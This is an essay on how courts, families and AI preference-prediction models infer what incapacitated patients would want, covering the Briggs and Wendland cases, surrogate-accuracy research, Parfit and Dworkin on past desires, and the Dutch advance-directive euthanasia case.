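English courts start from what Mr Justice Charles called a "very strong presumption" in favour of preserving life. He accepted that it applied fully here, since a contented life has value. A valid advance refusal of treatment would have settled the case, but Briggs had never made one. Lawyers for the health service argued that this suggested he would want treatment. Charles rejected this because most people never put such wishes in writing. Not signing a document shows a preference against it only if the person had thought about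 signing it.

The family therefore had to show what sort of man he was. He had served in the Gulf War and kept badges in a bedside drawer in memory of colleagues who had died. As a traffic officer he had attended serious crashes and visited some of the victims in hospital. He loved the outdoors, and once kept scuba-diving in an area after a shark attack had driven many tourists away. He was devoted to his wife and young daughter, and he thought care homes were no place for children to visit relatives.

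He had also talked about illness and injury many times. When his mother-in-law was dying of cancer and refused a feeding tube, he supported her and told Lindsey that he would never want one. He said he would not want to live like several badly injured or paralysed people in the news, among them the racing driver Michael Schumacher. A few months before his accident, he and his sister-in-law watched a television programme about a man on life support. She said she would want doctors to see what they could do, but he was adamant that he would want the machine turned off.

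None of these remarks concerned a minimally conscious state, and none described a life in which Briggs would be content. Charles first established what Briggs had thought about life-sustaining treatment while he had capacity, then asked what a man with those views would decide if he had heard all the evidence. He concluded that even the best possible outcome would horrify Briggs, because he could take no active part in anything he and his family had valued. Charles was "sure" of this, with no reasonable doubt, and held that it outweighed the presumption in favour of preserving life.

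The conversations support this conclusion much better than the character evidence does, because Briggs's remarks about feeding tubes and life support were about himself, spanned several years and were consistent. A brave soldier who loves his daughter might just as easily want every extra day with her. Charles relied on Briggs's courage mainly for the narrower point that the prospect of a painful death would not have changed Briggs's mind.

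### What explains the different results

Neither the standard of proof nor the wording of the legal test explains why Briggs's family succeeded and Rose Wendland failed. Charles said he had no reasonable doubt, which is at least as demanding a standard as clear and convincing evidence. As written, California law gave a patient's wishes more weight than the English Act did. It required a conservator to follow those wishes if she knew them, whereas the English Act made them one factor among several.

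The quality of the evidence explains part of the difference. Briggs's family could describe more remarks, made on more occasions, and they all agreed about what he would want. Robert Wendland spoke once in grief and once during a family quarrel, and his mother and sister opposed his wife. Wendland could also do more than Briggs, so it was harder to say he was in the state he had dreaded. But Katie's account matched her father's condition at least as well as Briggs's remarks matched his own.

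The courts also treated past remarks differently. The California judges looked for something close to an instruction, so the fact that Robert had not described his own future condition counted heavily against Rose. Charles used the remarks as a guide to the patient's values, then worked out what those values implied for a situation the patient had never imagined.

An earlier English case, *Re M*, supports this explanation. The patient had been minimally conscious for more than eight years. She had said more than once that she would not want to depend on others in a nursing home. When the case of Tony Bland, a man in a vegetative state, was in the news, she had said it would be better to let him die. Mr Justice Baker gave her remarks little weight because she had never considered being minimally conscious and there was "no way of knowing her current views". He was applying the same Act as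 Charles to remarks much like those of Briggs. Charles replied that nobody can know the current views of a patient who cannot communicate, and that since *Re M* the Supreme Court had told judges to ask what the patient's attitude would probably be.

If judges require a patient to have described his exact condition, they will keep alive many people who would have refused treatment, because hardly anyone thinks about minimally conscious states in advance. If judges reason from the patient's values instead, the outcome depends on how well his family and the judge understood him, so it is important to know how often families are right about what a patient would want.

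### How often relatives and models are right

Researchers usually test surrogates' accuracy by describing an imaginary illness to someone with capacity and asking what treatment they would want. They then ask a relative to guess the answer. The best-known figure comes from a 2006 systematic review by Shalowitz and colleagues, which covered 16 studies and 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and found that surrogates guessed correctly about 68% of the time. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that even close relatives rarely do better. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures*, a review of research on prediction, reports that the decisions of estranged relatives, friends and court-appointed surrogates are often no better than chance.

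These percentages mean little without a baseline. A coin toss answers a yes-or-no question correctly half the time, but always giving the more common answer usually does better. If 60% of people want resuscitation, a stranger who always answers "yes" will be right 60% of the time. A relative who is right 68% of the time is eighteen points more accurate than a coin toss but only eight points more accurate than that stranger.

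The same caution applies to computer models. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke and colleagues used survey data from 1,811 older people in Switzerland to build the first working system for predicting patients' preferences. Their models predicted whether a person wanted resuscitation with up to 70.6% accuracy, which they judged to be at least as good as typical estimates for human surrogates. But *Older adults’ medical preferences for the end of life*, which draws on the same survey, found that most older adults wanted resuscitation. Always answering "yes" would therefore have beaten a coin toss here too, so the models' advantage over knowing nothing about the individual is smaller than it looks.

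Tina Cheng and colleagues obtained a similar figure with a language model in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*. They gave GPT-4 some of the choices that 50 simulated patients had made between two treatments and asked it to predict others. It was right 70.5% of the time, though newer models are more capable than GPT-4. In another experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% with five sample choices to 64% with ten, then levelled off. Simulated patients are probably easier to predict than real ones, who change their minds and misread questions.

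In nearly all this work, researchers check predictions against what people said they would want in an imaginary illness, which may differ from what they would want in a real one. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, explain why this is hard to avoid. Researchers cannot ask a patient what she wants once she has lost capacity. She may die without regaining it, and if she recovers, the experience may have changed her mind. Earp and colleagues suggest also studying people shortly before they lose capacity, and again afterwards if they regain it. That would bring the test closer to the real decision but would not remove the problem.

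A single accuracy figure also combines different kinds of mistakes. Giving a patient unwanted treatment and letting someone die who wanted to live each count as one error, but only the first can be corrected later. The California court's standard reflects this difference. Neither an average relative nor any of these models would meet it, because being right seven times in ten leaves a great deal of doubt.

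The 68% is an average over many patients and scenarios, including patients who had never said anything useful on the subject, so it doesn't mean the Briggs family had a one-in-three chance of being wrong. Charles heard six witnesses, and the family could point to specific things Briggs had said. The figure is still a good reason to press relatives for what a patient actually said, since they may feel just as sure when they are wrong.

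### How stable treatment preferences are

A patient's inconsistency limits how well anyone can predict her answers. If she would give the same answer on two occasions only 80% of the time, someone who predicted her second answer from her first would be wrong 20% of the time. Earp and colleagues cite a study in which a language model, given interviews with people, predicted their attitudes and preferences almost as well as those people repeated their own answers two weeks later. Most of those questions had nothing to do with medicine, and two weeks is much shorter than the years that may pass between a patient's remark about life support and her stroke.

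People's preferences about treatment can change when they learn something new. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023), in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, surveyed older adults in Switzerland and found that those who overestimated how many patients survive resuscitation were more likely to want it. The survey doesn't show that correcting them would change their minds, since people who badly want to live may also be more hopeful about the odds. But if a man says "yes" because he thinks resuscitation usually works, his family still needs to know what he would say if he knew that it often fails.

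Repetition is some evidence that a preference is settled. Briggs said much the same thing during his mother-in-law's illness, about several people in the news, and again in the months before his accident. The evidence that Robert Wendland's views had lasted was weaker, because both conversations took place at bad moments in his life. Even a preference held for decades raises a further problem if the patient would now be content, as Briggs would have been in the best case. Charles followed what Briggs would have decided before his injury, and some philosophers would reject that choice.

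### The dispute over preference predictors

If relatives are wrong a third of the time, a more accurate computer program could spare some patients treatment they would have refused and save others from an early death. In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor. Researchers would survey many people about hypothetical illnesses, look for links between their answers and facts such as age, religion and education, and use those links to estimate what a particular patient would want.

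Earp and colleagues later proposed a Personalised Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, which they call a "digital psychological twin". It would be a language model further trained on the patient's own emails, posts and medical records, so that doctors and relatives could use it to predict what she would choose.

The public seems fairly receptive to patient preference predictors. In *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025) cite a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9% would want a predictor to play some part in decisions about them after a car accident, and 15.2% would not. In a smaller study, 21 of 26 people who had acted as surrogates supported using one. These results show that people would accept a predictor as a source of advice, but not that they would let it decide.

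Some critics say that a correct prediction is not enough to respect a patient's autonomy. They argue that a surrogate should decide for reasons the patient would have recognised as her own, and a model could reach the right answer from factors that meant nothing to her. Funer and Hempeler, drawing on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, add that a patient makes a choice by writing an advance directive, so the directive is more than evidence of what she would choose. This is close to Groll's distinction between claims and orders. On this view, even a perfect prediction of what she would prefer is not a decision she has made.

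Earp and colleagues accept that respecting people's autonomy involves more than satisfying their preferences. But when a patient has decided nothing in advance, her husband has to predict what she would want, just as a model does. He may understand her reasons far better than the model, which matters a good deal if it makes him more accurate or if she would have wanted him to decide. If she cared mainly about getting the right treatment, his understanding does not make up for choosing the wrong one.

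Inferring a patient's wishes from demographic data raises a different worry. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* points out that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, and attributes this to historical mistrust as well as cultural differences. A model trained on such records might keep a Black patient on a ventilator partly because other Black patients had good reason to distrust their doctors, even though her own values might be quite different.

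Some reliance on general facts is unavoidable, though. When nobody knows anything about a patient, the best-interests standard is based on what a reasonable person would want, which is also a generalisation. Statistics about people of the patient's age and religion may be less crude. The case for using a predictor is strongest for patients with no family or friends, because the alternative is often a guess by a court-appointed stranger. It is much weaker when a daughter can report what her mother said last year.

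The personalised version is supposed to avoid the demographic problem by learning about the individual. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that it cannot. If the patient's emails and messages contain evidence of what she would want, her family would do better to read them themselves. If they contain none, the model will fill the gap with patterns from the general population while sounding like her. It might, for example, predict that she would refuse life support because people who order Chinese food and watch horror films tend to refuse it, and her family could not tell that this was the reason.

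Marchegiani also objects that training a model on a patient's message strips away its context, including whether she was joking, whom she was talking to, and how long ago she wrote it. Courts rely on these details. The California judges discounted Robert Wendland's words partly because of the state he was in when he said them. Marchegiani would instead build a search tool that shows the family relevant passages word for word, with their dates and sources.

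That seems a better tool for most families, but the argument depends on useful evidence coming in the form of clear statements. In Briggs's case, no single remark was decisive, so the judge had to put together a dozen hints. A good model might find such a pattern across thousands of messages that no relative would have time to read. But nobody could check whether the pattern was real unless the model also showed the messages it relied on, which is much of what Marchegiani's tool does.

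Funer and Hempeler think that researchers should put at least as much effort into helping people state their wishes before they lose capacity as into predicting those wishes. They admit that many advance planning programmes have had low uptake and produced little serious reflection. But a person who discusses her wishes with a doctor can ask questions, correct false beliefs about treatments and make a decision that binds others, and a predictor lets her do none of these things.

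The two projects may become similar. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a system that researchers at the National University of Singapore are developing to learn a patient's priorities by putting scenarios to her. Other researchers have suggested having a predictor draft an advance directive, which the patient would then correct while she still has capacity. A prediction that she has read, changed and signed is her own decision, and her family would no longer have to guess. But if she approves the suggested answers without reading them, her family would know little more about what she wants, even though she signed.

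## Whether a past preference counts after the person has changed

Paul Briggs would have been content in the best outcome his doctors could foresee, but the judge followed what he would have decided before his injury. That makes sense only if a preference can still count after the person has lost it. Healthy people also lose preferences, and their cases are easier to think about because they can say what they want now.

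### Desires that lapse, fade or lose their reasons

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) examines the theory that a person has most reason to do whatever will best fulfil his desires over his whole life, even if he never learns that they were fulfilled. If the timing of a desire makes no difference, he should still give weight to desires he no longer has. Parfit thinks most people would find this hard to believe.

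Some past desires can be set aside without argument once the person no longer has them. Someone may want to swim when the moon rises, but only if he still feels like it by then. Parfit calls such a desire conditional on its own persistence. Many desires for pleasure are like this, since getting the thing would give no pleasure once the person had stopped wanting it.

Some desires are not conditional on the person continuing to have them. Parfit imagines that he works for fifty years to save Venice and pays regularly into a fund for it. He wants the city to survive, and wants to be one of its saviours, even if he later stops caring. Then he develops a new passion and does stop caring. If past desires count as much as present and future ones, and a strong desire counts for more the longer it lasts, his fifty-year desire may outweigh everything he wants now or will want in the few years he has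 left. It would then be irrational for him to stop paying, although he has no wish to continue.

A defender of the theory might reply that the person has changed his mind about Venice. Parfit accepts this reply for desires that rest on a value judgement or ideal. If the person wanted to save Venice because he thought it uniquely beautiful, and now thinks it isn't, he can ignore the old desire because he rejects what it rested on. The same holds for values that someone expects to have later. In an example Parfit borrows from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, a young man who loves risk and spontaneity predicts that in twenty years he will value security and status. If he thinks those values worthless, he can't sensibly give them the same weight as his present ones.

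People sometimes see a change in their values as corruption. Parfit mentions poets who choose worse and worse poems for each new edition of their selected works. A poet who suspected this of himself would have reason to trust his earlier judgement. But Parfit points out that he would then still believe what he used to believe, even if he cared about it less.

That leaves desires that simply fade. Between the ages of seven and twenty-four, Parfit most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later came to prefer another career. He lost the desire without ever deciding that poetry mattered less than he had thought. If past desires still count after they fade, he has a strong reason to write poems now, even though he no longer wants to at all.

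Luper's *Past Desires and the Dead* questions Parfit's argument that we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about. According to *Past Desires and Well-being*, a University of Oxford talk abstract, H. E. Baber thinks that fulfilling such desires does add to a person's well-being, provided the desires were not conditional on the person continuing to have them.

If Parfit may ignore what he used to want because he doesn't want it now, it also becomes harder to explain why he must take account of what he will want later. Someone who hides a friend's cigarettes needs that explanation if the justification is that the friend will be grateful in ten years.

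Relatives who say that a man "always wanted" something should find out how he stopped wanting it. If he wanted it only on the condition that he would still want it, or has since rejected his reasons for wanting it, the old desire gives them no reason to act. If the desire merely faded, it arguably still counts, but few people would think that Parfit's youthful wish to be a poet justified making him write poems after the wish had gone.

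### How much weight a past self should get

In *Prudence for changing selves* (2006), the philosopher Krister Bykvist considers choices that change what the chooser wants, such as that of someone who would prefer to be single if she married, and to be married if she stayed single. He concludes that what she prudentially ought to do doesn't depend on how she would have felt about a life had she never led it. If she marries, it doesn't matter how attractive marriage would have looked to her if she had stayed single.

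This removes the preferences of people she never became, but not preferences a person really had, such as Parfit's fifty years of caring about Venice. Yet some real past preferences seem to count for nothing. The philosopher R. M. Hare gives the example of someone who wanted to be a train driver as a young boy. Hardly anyone would think the grown man owes it to the boy to drive trains.

Hare also described a "liberal" who gives equal weight to the ideals of every well-informed and rational person. Parfit uses this example to answer people who think it arrogant to trust their present values over their former ones. If modesty requires a man to give his old ideals the same weight as his new ones, he must also give that weight to the ideals of everyone else who is as likely to be right, so his own past gets no special standing.

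In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) proposes that a person should choose by taking a weighted average of how her past, present and future selves value each option. In one of his cases, Blandine wanted for years to be a musician because she valued the emotional side of life. She has recently stopped valuing it and committed herself to particle physics. Friends ask her to join a band on the same day that a university offers her a place to study physics.

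Suppose that her past self would score the band 10 and physics 2, while her present and future selves would score the band 3 and physics 8. If w is the weight on her past self, and the other two share the rest, then

band = 10w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 7w

physics = 2w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 6w.

With a weight of 0.2 on the past, the band scores 4.4 and physics scores 6.8. The band scores higher only if that weight is more than 5/13, or about 0.38. The scores also have to mean the same thing for each self, and Pettigrew devotes a chapter to whether they can.

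A simple way to set the weights is to count every year equally. If Blandine wanted to be a musician for ten years and will value physics for forty, her past preference gets a weight of 0.2. But if a woman held one view for fifty years and a different one for her last five, the earlier view gets 0.91. Under this rule, the earlier view would outweigh almost any late change of heart, which is the problem Parfit found in the Venice case. Parfit's argument would give Blandine's past wish to be a musician no weight, because she no longer values what drew her to music.

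Pettigrew asks how Blandine should choose for herself. Even if the average favoured the band, her friends would not be justified in signing her up against her will. Other people have to weigh her past preferences against her present ones only if she loses the ability to decide.

### Margo and Ronald Dworkin's argument

As a medical student, Andrew Firlik met a woman named Margo who had Alzheimer's disease. She painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in no apparent order and did not seem to remember people's names. Carter (2022) reports in *Advance Directives* that Firlik called her "undeniably one of the happiest people" he had ever known.

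The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not the Gerald Dworkin who defined paternalism) used Margo as a test case in *Life's Dominion* (1993). He asks readers to imagine that she once signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia, and that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure. Her doctors must either ignore the directive or let her die even though she is happy.

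Dworkin thinks they should let her die, and he argues for this from both her autonomy and her welfare. On autonomy, he holds that we respect people's decisions to protect their capacity to lead a life that expresses their own character and convictions, which he calls integrity. He rejects the explanation that people usually know best what is good for them, because we leave persistent smokers alone even when we are confident that smoking is bad for them. He believes people with advanced dementia have lost the capacity to lead such a life. Margo last used that capacity on this subject when she signed the directive, so respecting her autonomy means following it.

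In philosophy, precedent autonomy is the authority that decisions a person made while they had capacity keep after they lose it. Dworkin's argument depends on the directive having this authority, because if it were only evidence of what is good for Margo, her doctors could reasonably give more weight to her obvious happiness.

In his argument from welfare, Dworkin distinguishes two kinds of interest. People have experiential interests in enjoying themselves and avoiding unpleasant experiences. They also have critical interests in achieving what they judge to make a life good, such as raising children well. A sailor may have a critical interest in the survival of his wooden boat, and Dworkin thinks it makes sense to preserve the boat for the sailor's sake even after he dies.

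Hawkins (2014), in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, sets out the assumptions that take Dworkin from this distinction to his conclusion. Dworkin assumes that the directive expresses a critical interest in not ending life with dementia, that patients at this stage have only experiential interests, and that critical interests matter more and can be fulfilled without the person's noticing. He concludes that dying is better for Margo, even though she would enjoy staying alive.

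Hawkins disputes a further assumption, that a desire someone no longer has can still help determine what is good for that person. Her example is Rupina, who wrote a similar directive. Rupina now has Alzheimer's disease, is mostly happy, and has told her carers that she is afraid of dying. Hawkins thinks antibiotics would be best for Rupina. She points out that competent people sometimes achieve exactly what they valued and find, in their own judgment, that they are no better off. Fulfilling a desire therefore isn't guaranteed to be good for a person just because the desire was autonomous.

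This seems right about welfare. It is hard to believe that doctors benefit a frightened woman who enjoys her days by withholding antibiotics. But Hawkins deliberately leaves open whether respect for Rupina's autonomy still requires the doctors to follow the directive. Dworkin had hoped to show that autonomy and welfare both favour letting such a patient die. If Hawkins is right, the two conflict, and Dworkin has to rely on autonomy alone.

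### Dresser's objection from present interests

Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, argued in 1986 that the law gives past preferences too much weight. In *Life, Death, and Incompetent Patients*, she points out that people judge what makes life worth living by the abilities and activities they have at the time. If illness changes those judgements, a competent patient can act on the change, but an incompetent one stays bound by what she said before. She can no longer value having made that choice, so following it doesn't benefit her and may harm her. Dresser wants decision-makers to ask what is in the patient's interests now.

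Her argument also covers the reverse of Margo's case, in which someone asked for every possible treatment and now finds life with it a torment. In *Conroy*, the New Jersey Supreme Court had said that doctors should not withdraw life-sustaining treatment from such a patient, even if she was in severe pain, if she had asked to be kept alive in spite of any pain. People who would readily follow Margo's directive may hesitate to follow this one, but both should bind if precedent autonomy has the authority Dworkin gives it.

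Dworkin can answer that the patient's critical interests remain hers even when she can no longer understand them, as the sailor's interest in his boat remains his. This explains how a past interest could matter now, but it doesn't show that the interest matters more than the pain. The sailor is also a convenient example because he loses nothing if his boat is preserved, whereas Margo loses the rest of her life if her directive is followed.

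In *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives*, the philosopher Eric Vogelstein argues that respecting people's autonomy means honouring only the desires they now hold competently. He describes Jane, who fiercely valued her intellect and independence and did not want to be remembered as someone who "withered away". She now has severe dementia, enjoys games and television, and shows no trace of her old values. Since Jane has no competent desire about treatment either way, Vogelstein holds that autonomy cannot settle whether to treat her. He concludes that her welfare should decide, and that she should get antibiotics.

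This would leave most directives in force. An unconscious or delirious patient usually still has her old desires, just as a sleeping person does, so doctors who follow her directive are honouring what she wants now.

John Davis, another philosopher, gives a good reason to hesitate. He argues that past desires usually look irrelevant because a new desire has replaced them. A baseball fan who no longer wants to attend every Red Sox game now wants to spend the evening with his family or watch at home. The man who gave up meat after fifty years also replaced his old desire, and he had full capacity when he chose his new diet. Neither example settles what to do for Jane, because she has no competent desire to replace the old one.

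Davis's argument allows that her old desire might count, but does not show that it does. People do generally think they should follow the wishes of the dead, who have no present desires. Vogelstein replies that this duty may have other sources. A will transfers property, for example, and a general duty of respect for the dead could explain why people shouldn't desecrate a grave even if the person buried there never thought about it.

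Jane also differs from someone who has changed her mind, as Blandine did about music. Jane lost the ability to think about her horror of dependence; she didn't reconsider it and decide it was foolish. So Parfit's best reason for ignoring an old desire, that the person now rejects the values behind it, doesn't apply to her. Her case is closer to his faded wish to be a poet, except that Parfit could reconsider that wish whenever he liked.

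### Whether people with dementia can still value things

The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska challenges Dworkin's claim that patients like Margo have only experiential interests. She uses accounts of people with Alzheimer's disease to argue that many of them can still value things. As Carter explains Jaworska's view, a person who values something, rather than merely wanting it, thinks she is right to value it, ties it to her sense of her own worth, and cares about it for more than the experience it gives her.

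Suppose a woman with dementia asks every day whether her daughter got home safely. She wants her daughter to be safe, so a comforting lie that left her daughter in danger would not give her what she wants. She may also think that a good mother ought to worry. If so, she values her daughter's safety, even if she asks again ten minutes later.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, Jaworska explains that Dworkin's idea of autonomy combines the ability to have convictions with the ability to carry them out in a complicated world. Dementia often destroys the second ability before the first, because a patient with little short-term memory cannot plan. Jaworska holds that having convictions is what matters morally, and that a surrogate can help carry them out. On this view, if a woman once prized independence above everything but now values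 her family instead, her surrogate should act on her current values.

Dworkin could reply that values produced by dementia are no more genuine than the opinions of someone on a hallucinogenic drug. But people on drugs recover and disown what they said. The woman with dementia may love her family for the rest of her life, and she probably loved them long before she fell ill. In Jaworska's example, some values are lost and others survive, which looks much less like a delusion.

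Jaworska's argument is weaker for Margo. Painting the same picture every day could reflect a belief that the picture is worth painting, but it could equally be a habit or a simple pleasure. Firlik's observation that Margo was happy doesn't show which it was. If Margo values nothing in Jaworska's sense, this argument gives no reason to put her present wishes above the directive.

Seana Shiffrin requires less mental capacity. She thinks that anyone who can still make choices and control her own experience has a will that deserves protection. In later work, Jaworska argues that a patient's interest in staying alive can outweigh her earlier interests even if she has lost the capacities of a person. She reasons that death would take everything the patient still has, while a period of senility can do only limited damage to the story of an otherwise successful life.

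### Whether she is the same person

A more radical objection is that Margo and the woman who signed the directive are different people. Dresser takes this from Parfit's view that personal identity is a matter of degree and depends on how strongly memories, intentions, beliefs and desires connect one time in a life with another. If dementia has broken nearly all of those connections, the woman who signed had no more right to refuse Margo's antibiotics than a stranger would.

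Dresser also retells a story of Parfit's that shows how hard it is to apply this view. A young Russian socialist expects to inherit large estates and wants to give them to the peasants. He signs a document giving the land away, which nobody can revoke without his wife's consent, and makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that the man who asks will be only his corrupted later self. Years later he asks. Parfit says the wife could plausibly believe that the older man can't release her from a promise she made to the younger one. Dresser wonders why she should keep a promise to someone who no longer exists when doing so would harm the husband she has.

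David DeGrazia answers the objection by denying that an individual must cease to exist when she loses the capacities of a person, because we may be simpler conscious minds that can survive the loss. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock accept for the sake of argument that a new individual may appear. They agree that nobody else may control her treatment if she is still a person. If she is not, they give the earlier person "something like a property right" over her successor, much as people have some say over what happens to their corpses. The comparison is uncomfortable because the successor, unlike a corpse, may enjoy painting or fear death.

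Jeff McMahan accepts that Margo is the same individual throughout, but argues that people's special concern for their own past and future should weaken as their psychological connections to it weaken. Margo's interests when she signed would then be nearly separate from her interests now, when she paints. He still sides with the earlier self, partly because she was rational and autonomous for most of Margo's life, and partly because he thinks a severely demented patient has no strong interest in continuing to live. Anyone who rejects that last claim can accept his account of identity and still give Margo medical treatment.

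Taken literally, the identity objection implies that Margo's husband is a widower and that her children could inherit her house, even though she is still alive. Few people would accept that, but the objection can rest on a weaker claim, that someone can remain the same person and still change so much that her old plans have less authority over her.

### Authenticity without a life story

Carter instead proposes deciding between the directive and Margo's present wishes by asking which is authentic. Dworkin measures authenticity by how well a preference fits the story of a whole life. Carter, who at eighteen was certain that life would be incomplete without a chance at a music career, doubts that people's lives have such stories or would be better for having them.

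Carter adapts philosopher John Christman's theory that a preference is authentic if the person would not feel deeply alienated from it after reflecting on it in various circumstances. Christman thought authenticity required an ability to reflect, but Carter lets decision-makers reflect on the patient's behalf, using her behaviour, her moods and what she says. They should imagine Margo as she is today, but able to reflect. Carter thinks this Margo would not reject her contentment but would feel alienated from the directive, and concludes that her doctors should treat her.

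Dworkin's example of a Jehovah's Witness who begs for a blood transfusion while delirious shows how the test works. Dworkin would refuse the transfusion because the man would deeply regret it when he recovered. Carter agrees, since the delirium will pass and the man would probably then disown his request. Carter treats an alcoholic's craving similarly if the alcoholic has made an informal self-binding directive by giving his partner the key to his wine cooler and telling her not to return it. Margo's dementia will not pass, so Carter sees no point in asking what she would think without it.

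Permanence probably doesn't matter this much. Suppose researchers found a cure for Alzheimer's disease and Margo was due to receive it next month. She would then resemble the Witness, and her present wish to live might become inauthentic if the cured Margo would disown it, even though her happiness would not have changed. Carter could accept this result, but it suggests that the test depends on a patient's prognosis as much as on her character.

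Imagining Margo with the ability to reflect raises another problem, because she might then start worrying again about how dementia affected her life as a whole. Carter sets this possibility aside because the real Margo shows no sign of that worry and will never have it. But if decision-makers ignore any objection that reflection might produce, imagining that she can reflect adds little to the observation that she is happy.

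Carter's approach is more useful for reading directives than for proving them inauthentic. Doctors using it look at the reasons behind each instruction and check which still hold. Suppose Margo had refused resuscitation because she didn't want to live with dementia, and also because resuscitation often breaks the ribs of frail patients and seldom saves them. She no longer minds living with dementia, but nothing suggests she has stopped minding pain, so her doctors should still follow the refusal. This works only if people write down their reasons as well as their decisions, and many never do.

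### The Dutch euthanasia case

A Dutch case concerned the advance request of a woman who, unlike Margo, was plainly suffering. Doctors diagnosed her with Alzheimer's disease in October 2012, and soon afterwards she signed a request for euthanasia with a clause about dementia. She had seen her mother and two of her brothers suffer from dementia in a nursing home, where her mother spent twelve years. In the version she signed in 2015, which Asscher and van de Vathorst (2019) quote in *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002*, she said that she did not want to live in a nursing home for people with dementia, and that she wanted euthanasia "when I think the time is right" and "at my request". In the 2012 version, which Pans (2022) reproduces, she began by saying that she wanted it while she was still to some extent competent.

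In January 2016 her GP judged that she was no longer competent to decide about euthanasia, and she moved into a nursing home soon afterwards. She was frightened and angry, wandered the corridors day and night, and hammered on doors and windows until her hands hurt. She said up to twenty times a day that she wished to die, though according to Pans's summary of the facts this wish came and went. The nursing home doctor consulted her family, her GP and two independent physicians, who agreed that euthanasia would meet the legal requirements.

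On 22 April 2016 the doctor mixed a sedative into the woman's coffee without telling her what was about to happen. As the doctor gave her the lethal drugs, the woman sat up. Her family restrained her while the doctor continued.

The regional review committee found that the doctor had not acted with due care. It thought the woman might have been asking for euthanasia either when she entered a nursing home or at an earlier time of her own choosing, and that she might have been resisting when she sat up. A disciplinary court agreed that the request was too ambiguous and gave the doctor a warning, its lightest penalty. In September 2019 a criminal court acquitted her. The judges thought the request was clear when read alongside the woman's conversations with family and doctors, and did not require her to confirm it when she could no longer understand what euthanasia was.

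The Dutch Supreme Court (2020) upheld the criminal court's reasoning. Prosecutors had appealed to clarify the law, and the acquittal would have stood either way. The justices ruled that a doctor may follow a written request from a patient with advanced dementia if the patient specifically asked for euthanasia in that situation. Doctors may interpret the request using other evidence of what the patient intended, but they may not grant it if her behaviour or words show that her condition differs from the one she had in mind. She must also be suffering unbearably, with no prospect of improvement.

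Because of this last requirement, the Dutch case doesn't show whether Dworkin or Dresser is right. Dworkin could support euthanasia because the woman had asked for it, and Dresser's approach might support it because she was suffering. Dutch law requires both a request and suffering. Margo is happy, so a Dutch doctor could not lawfully give her euthanasia, however clearly she had asked for it. But Margo's imagined directive only refuses treatment, and letting her die of pneumonia is less drastic than giving her a lethal injection.

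Asscher and van de Vathorst go further than the law, arguing that doctors morally ought to follow such a request even when the patient is not noticeably suffering, because many people who sign one have pictured themselves happily watching children's television and hate the idea. They also think dementia more often takes away people's old values than gives them new ones. Many Dutch doctors disagree. Before the case reached the criminal court, 220 physicians took out a large newspaper advertisement saying they would never perform euthanasia on someone who was unaware of it.

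By Carter's test, the woman's reasons still seem to hold. She had dreaded the nursing home, and once there she repeatedly said she loathed it. She showed no sign of the contentment that makes Margo's directive look out of date. Her wish to die came and went, but she was clearly suffering.

Anyone who relies on precedent autonomy faces a harder problem, because the woman had reserved the right to choose when the doctor should act. Her instruction to act "at my request" did not obviously apply once she could no longer make a request. The courts filled that gap with strong evidence of what she would have wanted, but to that extent the doctor was carrying out a decision that others had inferred as well as one she had made.

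Nobody could establish why she sat up. She may have been refusing or startled by the injection, but she was sedated and had advanced dementia, so she could not explain. The Supreme Court accepts that doctors may sedate such patients beforehand because the patients may behave irrationally or unpredictably. Sedation can spare a patient distress, but it also makes a refusal harder to recognise. A doctor who plans to sedate a patient therefore has to look for signs of a changed wish in the days before, while the patient can still show them.

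## The argument from a person's past life to a wish to live

The Dutch woman had put her wish to die in writing years before anyone acted on it. More often, a person's wish to die surprises her family, who say she can't really mean it. They infer from her past life that she now wants to live, pointing out that she has always looked after herself and that last month she was choosing a new kitchen.

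Anyone having thoughts of suicide can talk to someone at any hour by calling or texting 988 in the United States and Canada, or by calling Samaritans on 116 123 in the United Kingdom and Ireland. Elsewhere, a doctor or the local emergency number can help.

The family's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. For years she has kept herself alive, sought care when she was ill and made plans.
2. People who do these things usually prefer living to dying.
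3. A preference that someone has held for years usually persists.
4. So if she suddenly chooses to die, she probably still prefers, on the whole, to live.

This form of the argument is a reconstruction, and the writers who come closest to it defend only parts of it. *Depression, Self-Love, Time, and the "Right" to Suicide*, by Bursztajn, Gutheil and colleagues, warns courts against mistaking a temporary state for a person's "enduring, mature values", but its argument rests mainly on the usual course of depression. The blog post *Why Assisted Suicide is Wrong* defends trusting the wishes people have about living or dying when they are not depressed, on the assumption that depression hides a deeper wish to live. Its writer admits that this seems "kind of unfair", because it assumes in advance that nobody really wants to die.

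The words "on the whole" in the conclusion could refer to what she wanted until last month, what she still wants despite her despair, or what she will want next year. Her past conduct is direct evidence only of what she used to want.

### Years of staying alive

Someone who wears a seatbelt, takes her blood-pressure tablets and sees a doctor about a lump seems to choose life repeatedly. But much of this is habit, like buying the same newspaper every day, because most people never consider the alternative.

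A hard decision is better evidence of a wish to live, because a patient who goes through a year of harsh treatment to survive has probably thought about whether living is worth it. The philosopher David Velleman (1999) recalls in *A Right of Self-Termination?* that when he was starting a year of chemotherapy, "mere survival sounded pretty good to me".

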